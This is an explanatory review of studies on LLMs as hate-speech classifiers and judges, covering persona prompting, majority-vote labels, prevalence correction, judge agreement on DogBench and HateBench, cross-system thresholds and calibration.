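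The researchers then had Solar, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, label everything again, using persona prompts that copied each annotator's traits. Only 3.3% of the pairings differed significantly in Solar's labels. In the 36 pairings where both the humans and the personas showed a bias, the direction and strength of the human and persona biases were essentially unrelated (r = −0.11).

The model looks less biased than people by this measure, but the measure only compares personas with one another, so a model that applied the same unfair standard under every persona would get a perfect score. Replacing a varied group of annotators with such a model would remove their disagreement without showing who was right. Solar and the three other models tested are small and old, so newer ones may imitate people better.

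### What a majority vote hides

A majority vote turns annotators' disagreements into a single gold label. In the versions of the datasets that Piot and colleagues used, a 2–1 vote decided 13% of the labels in DETESTS, 31% in HateXplain and 30% in Measuring Hate Speech. On these items, a model that gives the same label as the outvoted annotator is scored as wrong.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined these splits in HateXplain, whose annotators chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". In 43% of the disputed test posts, every annotator chose either "offensive" or "hate speech", and they disagreed only on which. Piot and colleagues count "offensive" as not hateful, so their models had to make the same distinction that divided these annotators.

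Most of this disagreement seems to come from annotators judging the same words differently rather than from carelessness. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led to their choice of label. When two of them disagreed about whether a post was offensive or hateful, the words they highlighted still overlapped substantially 73% of the time.

Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the majority labels. It was 80% accurate on posts that people agreed about and 58% accurate on the rest, but its average confidence was still 71% when it got an offensive-or-hateful case wrong. The majority labels did not show that these cases were disputed.

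A majority vote can also hide a small group's opinion almost completely. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to the group that a coded insult targets, and three randomly chosen annotators label each post. Group members will be the majority on only 2.8% of posts. If only they recognise the insult, its gold label will nearly always be "harmless", and a model that correctly flags it will be marked wrong.

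### Correcting a rate

A researcher who wants to know how common hate speech is doesn't need every label to be right, as long as the size of the errors is known. Let θ be the true share of hateful posts, r the model's recall and f its false positive rate. The share of posts that the model flags is then

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with r and f estimated from a human-labelled sample.

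If a model with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5% flags 12% of posts, the true share of hateful posts is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%.

Another group of users might have the same true rate of 9.3%, but a false positive rate of 15%, perhaps because they often use reclaimed slurs. The model would flag 0.80 × 9.3% + 0.15 × 90.7% = 21% of their posts, so they would appear to post nearly twice as much hate as everyone else. Correcting with the overall error rates still gives (0.21 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 21%, so the researcher has to measure this group's false positive rate separately.

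The formula also needs more human labels than one might expect. With a random sample of 500 labelled posts, about 47 would be hateful, and the corrected estimate would be 9.3% plus or minus 2.8 points. Counting the hateful posts in the sample, without the model, would give 9.3% plus or minus 2.6 points, which is slightly more precise.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human count and uses the model only to adjust it:

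estimate = hateful share of sample + λ × (flagged share of all posts − flagged share of sample)

If the sample has a smaller share of flagged posts than the full collection, it probably has too few hateful ones as well, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ depends on how strongly the model's labels correlate with the human ones. In this example, PPI++ would narrow the margin of error to about 1.9 percentage points, which matches the margin from hand-labelling roughly 900 posts without the model.

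The older formula is more useful when a researcher measures the error rates once and reuses them, for example to track a platform month by month. This assumes that the rates stay the same, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own use of the formula on scientific peer reviews. The assumption is especially risky for coded hate, because recall will fall as people invent codes that the model hasn't seen. Very small samples can also produce impossible estimates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of film and product recommendations, one error rate was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

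### When hate is rare

No correction works well if hateful posts are very rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. A model with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 5.2% of such tweets. If the researcher had measured the false positive rate as 5.2%, the corrected estimate of the share of hateful tweets would fall from 0.29% to 0.02%. Hand-labelling a random sample of 500 tweets wouldn't help either, because it would contain only one or two hateful ones.

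GPT-5.1 achieved high recall on these tweets only at very low precision. The older classifiers also labelled tweets badly, but they ranked them well. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. About one in 22 tweets in that group would be hateful, roughly 15 times the overall rate, so human reviewers could usefully start there.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which reviewers work down a list ranked by this score and early engagement, such as likes and replies. The system would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate with the number of moderators Twitter reported. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

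## Models judging other models' output: DogBench and HateBench

Companies also need to know whether a chatbot will produce hateful text itself. A single safety test can generate more than 10,000 replies. Few teams have time to read that many, so they often use an LLM judge to score them. Any consistent mistake by the judge then affects the safety scores of every model in the test.

### How DogBench grades a reply

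Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, introduce DogBench, a set of 11,150 prompts made by putting 223 dog whistles from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary into 50 templates. For comparison, they put 118 openly toxic terms into the same templates. Ten models from 2025 or earlier answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. On average, the models gave harmful replies to 16.7% of the prompts with a dog whistle and 3.8% of those with an openly toxic term.

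The two sets of replies had different grading scales. Grades of 2 and above count as harmful:

| Grade | Prompts with dog whistles | Prompts with toxic terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 1 | Harmless | Harmless |
| 2 | Implied harm | Explicit harm |
| 3 | Explicit harm | (not used) |

Nearly all the harm was implicit. Liu and colleagues give a full breakdown for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. With dog whistles, 16.5% of its replies were implicitly harmful and only 0.3% were explicitly harmful. With toxic terms, 5.8% were harmful. If only explicit harm counted in both conditions, this model would have a higher rate of harmful replies with toxic terms than with dog whistles.

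For the toxic terms, Claude also had instructions to count replies that justify or normalise harmful attitudes, so the two scales are more similar in practice than their labels suggest. The more important difference is that Claude received the hidden meaning of each dog whistle and had to interpret the reply in light of it.

DogBench's list includes "school choice", "religious freedom" and "property rights". The harmless grade covers neutral, critical and educational uses of a term, but the instructions don't mention favourable uses in the ordinary sense. Claude could easily grade a model's ordinary argument for letting parents choose their children's school as implied harm if it takes "school choice" in the hidden sense. Some of the 16.7% may therefore be conventional political opinion. The toxic terms don't have this problem because few people defend a slur in its ordinary sense.

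The harm rate also isn't enough to answer the question in the paper's title, because responses with different causes could get the same grade. A model that defends "school choice" might not recognize the code, might recognize it and defend the phrase anyway, or might reasonably assume that the user means schools.

### What 92.6% agreement is worth

To check the judge model, Liu and colleagues had people grade a random sample of 500 replies. Claude's grades matched the human grades on 92.6% of them, and GPT-5's matched on 88.4% of a sample, so the researchers chose Claude as the judge.

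These percentages aren't corrected for chance. The paper doesn't report kappa, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that people and the judge each called 16.7% of the replies harmful. They would agree on 72% by chance, which gives:

- Claude: (0.926 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) ≈ 0.73
- GPT-5: (0.884 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) ≈ 0.58

If the percentages refer to the exact grade, chance matches would be rarer and the true kappas could be higher. Either way, Claude's agreement seems good, and GPT-5's is further behind than it looks from the percentages.

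Claude and the human graders disagreed on 37 of the 500 replies, too few to overturn the main result. Even if all 37 were harmless replies to dog whistles that Claude had wrongly graded as harmful, the harm rate for dog whistles would be about 9%, still more than twice the rate for toxic terms. But this check can't reveal a problem with the grading rules. If the human graders followed the same rules, they would have agreed with Claude about school choice too.

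### HateBench: a judge that flags too much

The original *HATEBENCH* study (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger check on an LLM judge. It collected 7,838 texts that six LLMs had written about 34 groups, such as Muslims, women and disabled people. Two of the researchers labelled each text using the UN's definition of hate speech, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.85.

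Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study with newer models. They couldn't label all the new texts by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, and first tested it on the original ones:

| | Judge says hateful | Judge says harmless | Judge says not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People say hateful** | 3,342 | 270 | 29 |
| **People say harmless** | 748 | 3,430 | 19 |

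GPT-5-mini matched 86.4% of the human labels, compared with 92.6% for Claude on DogBench. But the counts give a kappa of about 0.73, the same as the estimate for Claude, because chance agreement is much lower for the texts GPT-5-mini judged, nearly half of which were hateful.

GPT-5-mini erred heavily towards over-flagging, labelling 17.8% of the harmless texts hateful and only 7.4% of the hateful ones harmless. This may be safer when screening a chatbot before release, but it inflates counts of hateful texts. In a hand-checked sample of 900 of the new texts, GPT-5-mini labelled about 275 hateful, while people labelled about 235. If the sample is typical, people would have found about 4,300 hateful texts in the whole new collection, compared with the model's 5,054.

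Some of the disagreement reflects how hard the texts were to label. GPT-5-mini did worst on texts by OPT, an old Meta model whose output was sometimes barely coherent. Its label differed from the human label on 28.9% of them, and the human labellers also agreed least on these texts (alpha of 0.61). Difficulty doesn't explain its 16.7% mismatch rate on texts by GPT-4, where the labellers' alpha was 0.96. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and noticed that the profanity misled older hate speech detectors. It may also have misled GPT-5-mini.

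The judge's F1 also varied by group. It was about 0.75 for texts about Asian people, 0.76 for Black people and 0.77 for non-binary people, but 0.96 for Christians and Mormons. F1 tends to be lower for groups with a smaller share of hateful texts, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. That share ranged from 38% to 53% across groups in the new collection, which would move F1 only from 0.83 to 0.88 at the judge's overall error rates. The scores don't show whether GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged harmless texts about Asian and Black people or missed hatred against them. If a company used it to test a chatbot, wrongly flagging harmless texts would push the chatbot to avoid talking about these groups, while missing hatred would leave them less protected.

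GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, labeled no texts as hateful among those by three other OpenAI models, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. Becker and colleagues checked this suspicious result by hand and found no hateful texts among 100 from each of the three models.

HateBench is easier than DogBench in that few of its texts require knowledge of coded language. Its prompts asked for negative, neutral or positive statements about a named group, so many of the texts are plainly hostile or plainly friendly. Real posts are harder to classify. TweetHate, one of the best detectors in the study, had an F1 of 0.84 on the original LLM-written texts and 0.66 on posts by people.

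### Judging the quality of a reply

LLM judges do much worse when they have to decide how good a reply to hate speech is. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, tested 12 open models on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge a hateful message. Experts had already scored the 1,400 replies, all written by people, on four qualities:

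- relevance, or how well the reply addresses the hateful message
- coherence, or whether it makes specific arguments that hold together
- aggressiveness
- suitableness, or whether someone could post it without editing

The models scored each reply alone and also chose the better of two replies to the same message. The researchers also derived a choice for each pair from the model's separate scores. For each quality, the table gives the highest kappa with the experts among 36 combinations of model and prompt, so it overstates how well the models typically agreed with the experts.

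| Quality | Single scores | Direct choice between two | Choice derived from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Suitableness | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The single-score kappas are very low even though they give partial credit for near misses. For suitableness, no model did better than random scoring could plausibly have done, on either single scores or direct choices.

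Part of the problem is that nothing fixes what each score on a scale means. The experts were harsh, giving 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence. A model can rank the replies in roughly the same order as the experts and still disagree about which deserve a 2. In one test, Qwen 2.5 72B's coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts' scores, but a kappa of only 0.17. Several other models gave every reply a 1, so their kappa was zero.

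Comparing two replies removes the problem of harsh or generous marking, yet the best kappa was still only 0.35. Quality seems harder to judge than hatefulness for other reasons too. A judge of hatefulness answers a yes-or-no question using a written definition, and a slur or threat often makes the answer clear. Many different replies to the same hateful message can be good, and whether one is fit to post depends on who is posting it and whom they hope to persuade. The replies were also all genuine attempts at counterspeech, so they differed less than the hateful and friendly texts in HateBench.

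The difference in task explains only part of the gap between the studies. GPT-5-mini is newer than the models tested on counterspeech, and those models had to give a score without writing out any reasoning. Alali and colleagues also note that in earlier work GPT-4 tracked the same experts' scores much better than open models did. A current frontier model would probably get higher kappas than these. But a judge's good record on hatefulness is weak evidence that it can judge quality. Bavaresco (2025) found that agreement with people varied both between and within tasks, and recommends checking a judge against human labels for each new task.

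The models agreed with one another far more than with the experts. OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other when choosing the more coherent of two replies, while OLMo's kappa with the experts was 0.21. A researcher who had only the models' answers might take their agreement as a sign that both were right.

### When the judge has the same blind spot

Shared mistakes are especially damaging in tests of coded hate. Suppose a chatbot recognises 70 out of 100 codes and gives harmful replies to the other 30. A judge that recognises a random 70 of the codes will catch about 21 of these failures, while a judge that recognises the same 70 will catch none and give the chatbot a perfect safety score.

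Real models fall between these extremes, but their mistakes overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, and that judges favour models that resemble them, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41%). Using a judge from another company therefore helps less than one might hope.

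On HateBench's original texts, which humans labelled, TweetHate narrowly beat OpenAI's moderation model. On the new texts, which GPT-5-mini labelled, OpenAI's model came first on every measure. Becker and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI made both the detector and the judge, but the texts had also changed, so the cause isn't certain.

The obvious remedy is to give the judge the correct answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on finance, maths and reasoning questions, where GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers. When GPT-4o used its own answer as a reference, its kappa with experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it hadn't. Expert-written reference answers largely fixed the problem. With one, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without one.

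DogBench applies the same remedy by giving Claude the hidden meaning of each term, so Claude doesn't need to know that "cosmopolitan" can mean "Jewish" to notice that a reply endorses the coded claim. This strengthens the benchmark but makes the result depend on the glossary. Krumdick and colleagues found that a wrong reference was worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a correct human-written reference, 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. A glossary entry can be correct in general and still be the wrong reference for a particular reply, as with the argument about schools.

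LLM judges also often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training, according to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). That study covered only factual questions with deliberately swapped answers, but a judge might make a similar error with a dog whistle, reading "Skype" only as software even when the reference answer identifies it as coded.

The remedy also works only for codes that someone has already written down. To estimate what a judge would miss on newer codes, researchers could have it grade the same DogBench replies twice, with and without the hidden meanings. People who know the codes could then read the replies it flags only when it has the meanings, and separate the harmful ones it can't recognise by itself from ordinary opinions that look suspicious to it only because of the glossary.

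## The same text given to different systems and personas

A platform that buys a moderation system also adopts that system's standard for what counts as hateful. Two systems can score the same sentence very differently, and a single system can change its classification when prompted to answer as a socialist instead of a conservative.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: two moderation models, from OpenAI and Mistral; four general-purpose LLMs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3; and Google's Perspective API. All are about two years old, so their exact scores matter less now than how the systems differed.

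### Building 1.3 million sentences

Each hateful sentence had up to four parts:

1. "All" or "some".
2. One of 125 groups. These included races, religions and sexual orientations, but also anti-vaxxers, "woke people" and animal rights activists. Some entries were slurs.
3. A hateful phrase.
4. Optionally, one of 70 endings that called for action, from mild hostility to specific harm.

Using every combination gave 2 × 125 × 54 × 71 = 958,500 sentences, with "no ending" counted as one of the 71 endings. (The paper lists 55 phrases, but its total implies 54.) Every group therefore appeared in the same 7,668 sentences. Fasching and Lelkes added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences to see what the systems would flag by mistake.

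Fasching and Lelkes required the LLMs to return both a score and a yes-or-no verdict. They did not define hate speech, because they wanted to see which definition each model would apply by default.

### Scores and thresholds

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation model. Two groups show how the systems differed:

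| System | Attacks on "woke people" | Attacks on Christians |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Mistral moderation | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The range of scores for "woke people" is 0.53, but the range for all groups together is 0.43, so most of the disagreement is about how high to score hateful sentences in general. The scores also don't all measure the same thing. A moderation model's score is its confidence that a text breaks a rule, while Perspective's is a toxicity score, so 0.6 from one and 0.9 from another could lead to the same decision.

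OpenAI's moderation model is the clearest case of a system treating groups differently. Its score nearly doubled when the target changed from "woke people" to Christians, while the other systems in the table moved by 0.03 to 0.12. This probably reflects a definition that protects religion but not political opinion, which is a common distinction. Whether it counts as bias depends on whether the platform using the model wants to make the same distinction.

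Across all systems, scores varied most for groups defined by education, shared interests or class, and least for sexual orientation, gender and race. This is partly a ceiling effect, because attacks on gay people averaged 0.82 and had little room to vary upwards. The pattern is also consistent with how hate speech is defined, since nearly every definition covers race but few mention education.

Fasching and Lelkes also estimated each system's threshold, the score at which its verdict switches from "not hate speech" to "hate speech". The two moderation models had fixed thresholds of about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.63 for Mistral's. The LLMs' thresholds depended on the group the sentence was about. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians, so a sentence it scored at 0.45 would probably count as hate speech if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asians.

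The thresholds for slurs are less reliable. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence containing some slurs, so their thresholds for those slurs were effectively zero, with no real switching point to estimate. Mistral Large's threshold for anti-Black slurs was above 0.6, but it often refused to score sentences with pejorative terms, so that figure covers only the sentences it scored.

In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes objects that technology companies decide what people may say "without any consistent standard". Differences between companies can be justified, since a forum for teenagers and a forum for political argument should have different rules, but a threshold that nobody chose or wrote down is harder to defend.

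### Kind words and slurs

Most systems' scores for positive sentences without slurs averaged below 0.02, but Mistral's moderation model and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's model scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's moderation model scored them 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high scores as false positives, but flagging those sentences would be correct on a platform that bans praise for the Klan.

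The systems disagreed even more about sentences that praised a group but named it with a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". With the most severe anti-Black slur, the average score was 0.62. For statements with racial slurs, especially anti-Black ones, Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's moderation model gave scores from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude's scores evidently depended more on the slur, and the OpenAI model's more on the praise.

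Fasching and Lelkes call these sentences implicit hate speech. That is the natural reading if the speaker is an outsider, but a member of the group might be using a reclaimed slur with affection. The template doesn't specify the speaker, so neither Claude nor OpenAI's model is clearly wrong.

### What invented sentences can show

Invented sentences help isolate the effect of the group's name. In real posts, attacks on Muslims and attacks on women differ in vocabulary, length and subject, any of which could cause a gap in a model's scores. If the sentences are identical except for the name, the gap can only come from the name and what the model associates with it.

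Template sentences are much worse for predicting what a system will do on a platform. The million hateful sentences come from about 54 phrases, so the study covers far less variety than its size suggests. None of the sentences is part of a thread or a joke, or has an identified speaker. Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that their templates can't reproduce coded language or new slang, so a system could score well on every template and still miss the coded use of "cosmopolitan".

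Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied the same group-swapping idea to current models using HateCheck, an established set of test sentences with gold labels. They took 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups and tested four Chinese models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On the whole test set, the average of each model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones was at least 95%.

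Even so, two of the models, Hy4 and DeepSeek, missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. The gap was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. Hy4 missed about 10% of the hateful statements about women and under 2% of the others. For example, it passed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but flagged the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group.

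Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected trait. The gaps shrank slightly, to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's gap for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and some of its new misses came with the explanation that immigrants weren't on the list. A platform that adds a definition to the prompt should therefore check which groups the definition leaves out.

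Some of the gap for women may come from the templates. "I really am just going to murder that woman" could be about a boss or a sister, because "woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the trait. HateCheck labels both versions hateful, but a human reader might also hesitate over the first. The templates don't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening".

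The false positives were more reassuring, because differences between groups mostly disappeared once the wording was the same. Much of the remaining difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. All four models got the same 26 sentences wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such cases. Of the 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck doesn't protect, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck counts these as not hateful, so the models were applying a broader definition of hate than HateCheck does.

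### Safety training and political personas

The prompt can also assign the model a point of view. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) gave political personas to models with heavy safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful output, and to "uncensored" models, which had little of it. Some people expect uncensored models to be more objective about hate speech because they have fewer built-in moral rules to distort their answers.

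The safety-trained models were more accurate, scoring 69.0% on the paper's strict measure, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored ones. The uncensored models were also easier to influence with a persona and shifted more readily with the politics they were assigned.

The gap of 4.9 points is not strong evidence that safety training helps. In the 2025 preprint of *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, the safety-trained models scored 78.7% and the gap was 14.6 points, so the result evidently depends on the analysis or the set of models. Selvaganapathy and Nasim also caution that they compared models as deployed, which can differ in ways other than safety training.

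Both kinds of model failed badly on irony and did much better for some target groups than for others. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured the differences between groups in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, using eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and 13,320 real posts about ten groups. They reported AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people, but 0.57 for posts about women and 0.58 for posts about Black people.

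Each of the eight models did worst on posts about either women or Black people. These are real posts, so the ones about women may be harder to classify. But Wang and Song found a gap for women with the wording held constant, so difficulty is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Over-sensitivity and overconfidence

Older models had a reputation for flagging anything that mentioned a minority. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) documented this on two of its three datasets of implicit hate speech. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral often flagged harmless text that combined a sensitive group with a sensitive topic, such as the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". On the *Latent Hatred* data, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5 didn't have this problem and, if anything, missed too much hate speech.

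Wang and Song found few group differences in false positives, so the problem has probably shrunk, but it hasn't disappeared. The MiniMax model they tested wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, labelled more than half of the merely "offensive" posts in a HateXplain sample as hate speech under nearly every persona. Human annotators often disagree about that distinction too, so this is weaker evidence of over-sensitivity than flagging a news headline.

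Mistakes like these would do less harm if the model also indicated which verdicts were doubtful. This is where calibration matters, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 20 points |
| 65% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0 |

The model is well calibrated when it expresses doubt but overconfident otherwise. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each by its share of the verdicts, which gives 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

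Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without being useful. The model in the table is right 73% of the time, so if its confidence score were 73% for every verdict, its calibration error would be zero. But a platform couldn't use identical scores to decide which posts to send to a human.

Zhang and colleagues measured the model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, by repeating the question with different prompts and counting how often the answers agreed, and by reading the probability it assigned to its answer. Each method's scores clustered in a narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard, so a method looked well calibrated when the model's accuracy happened to fall near that range.

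None of the three separated right answers from wrong ones well on the harder data. AUC here is the chance that a correct verdict gets higher confidence than an incorrect one. On *Latent Hatred*, GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.58 when it stated its confidence as a percentage and 0.67 when the researchers used its answer probabilities. Mixtral's stated percentages had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

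The confidence percentages that models gave in this study were often too low, whereas Selvaganapathy and Nasim found overconfidence throughout. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues included six worked examples with confidences between 60% and 90%, which the models may have imitated.

Stated confidence is more informative in some of the 2026 models. Wang and Song report AUCs of 0.93 for GLM and 0.90 for DeepSeek, though HateCheck's sentences are easier than real implicit hate. MiniMax had an AUC of 0.78, and 84% of its errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a platform that sent only verdicts below 0.9 to human reviewers would miss those errors. A platform would need to test its own model's confidence separately from its accuracy, since MiniMax was only about one point less accurate than GLM.

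### What a political persona changes

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, chose their personas by having the models take the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. Each model answered it under 200,000 invented personas, and the researchers kept the 400 with the most extreme answers, 100 from each corner of the compass.

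These personas hardly affected accuracy. On 10,000 posts, Llama 3.1 70B was 78.0% accurate without a persona and 78.3% on average with one. But it flagged 31.5% of posts when given an authoritarian right-wing persona and 36.7% when given a libertarian left-wing one, a difference of about 520 posts. Based on the reported precision, about 210 of these extra posts were hateful and about 310 were harmless, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

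The effect was larger on 688 abusive Reddit posts aimed at political groups. The table shows the share of these posts that each model flagged under left-wing and right-wing personas.

| Target of the post | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 42% | 61% | 41% |
| Right-wingers | 57% | 43% | 63% | 76% |
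| Republicans | 51% | 41% | 56% | 68% |

The small Llama model flagged more content under left-wing personas, regardless of the target. The large Llama model and Qwen2.5 32B flagged more attacks on their persona's own side. The more capable models were better at imitating partisans, which is undesirable in a moderator. However, the personas were deliberately extreme, and many definitions of hate speech don't cover political groups, so the models had little guidance besides the persona.

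Debevc and colleagues tested milder political personas and also varied the rest of the prompt, using 300 combinations of wording for each model and persona. On the Political Compass Test, a laissez-faire persona moved Gemma 3 12B's economic score from −2.7 to +6.9 on a scale from −10 to 10. But the effect on hate speech verdicts was modest, and for most models it was about as large as the effect of rewording the question. This analysis pooled posts about all ten groups, which would hide shifts in opposite directions like those in the table.

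Yang and colleagues also found that politics mattered more than most other traits. They gave three models 21 personas that each specified one trait, such as age, religion or education. For Mistral Medium, the labels given under different political personas had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57, compared with 0.83 or more for every other kind of trait. The right-wing persona matched the human labels better than the left-wing one for two of the models. The models tended to over-flag and the right-wing persona reduced that, so the closer match doesn't show that right-wing people are better judges of hate.

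In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which is popular but has a poor reputation among research psychologists. They first asked 293 people to state their type and label 20 tweets. ESFPs labelled 67.5% of the tweets as hate speech, and ENFPs more than 60%. With about 18 people per type on average, small differences like this could easily be chance.

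The researchers then gave the types to four small models as personas. On a larger sample from the same dataset, Qwen 2.5 7B gave different labels under ESFP and ENFP to 63% of the tweets, although people of those two types had answered much alike. It leaned towards "yes" on every tweet as an ESFP, so as an ENFP it must have flagged only about 37%.

### Different publics or no stable basis?

A reasonable argument for personas is that they could reveal minority views that a majority vote hides. If a model could answer as a Black woman or an elderly Muslim would, a platform could cheaply consult many groups before deciding on a rule.

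*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) found that, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, personas from the group a post targeted were generally better at detecting hate, while personas from outside the group were better at recognising harmless posts. People might be expected to differ in roughly this way, but a model that had only learned the stereotype that minorities take offence more easily would produce the same pattern. Detailed personas were more accurate overall than brief ones.

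To tell these apart, researchers have to compare each persona with real members of the group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, did this for 23 versions of open models, using human ratings of the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness and intimacy of other texts. They compared the full spread of ratings, not just the average, because a group whose members disagree has no single opinion for the model to reproduce.

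Their similarity score is based on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's spread of ratings into the group's:

similarity = 1 − (probability moved × steps moved) / 4

The 4 is the number of steps between the ends of the five-point scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. For models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047, a noticeable but not huge difference equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability by one step.

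Adding a persona made this worse. It tended to move the models closer to majority groups and further from the minority groups they were supposed to represent, especially on offensiveness, where personas that combined two traits increased the harm. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) likewise warns that adding more traits can reduce agreement with people. The asymmetry in Occhipinti and colleagues' results appeared only in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this training may be a cause.

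One of their examples shows how a persona can miss disagreement within a group. Four women rated an angry comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When given the persona of a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". This was a reasonable guess at the most common answer, but it reflected almost none of the disagreement. Four people are too few to establish what women think, but Giorgi and colleagues found the same loss of variety with Solar's personas.

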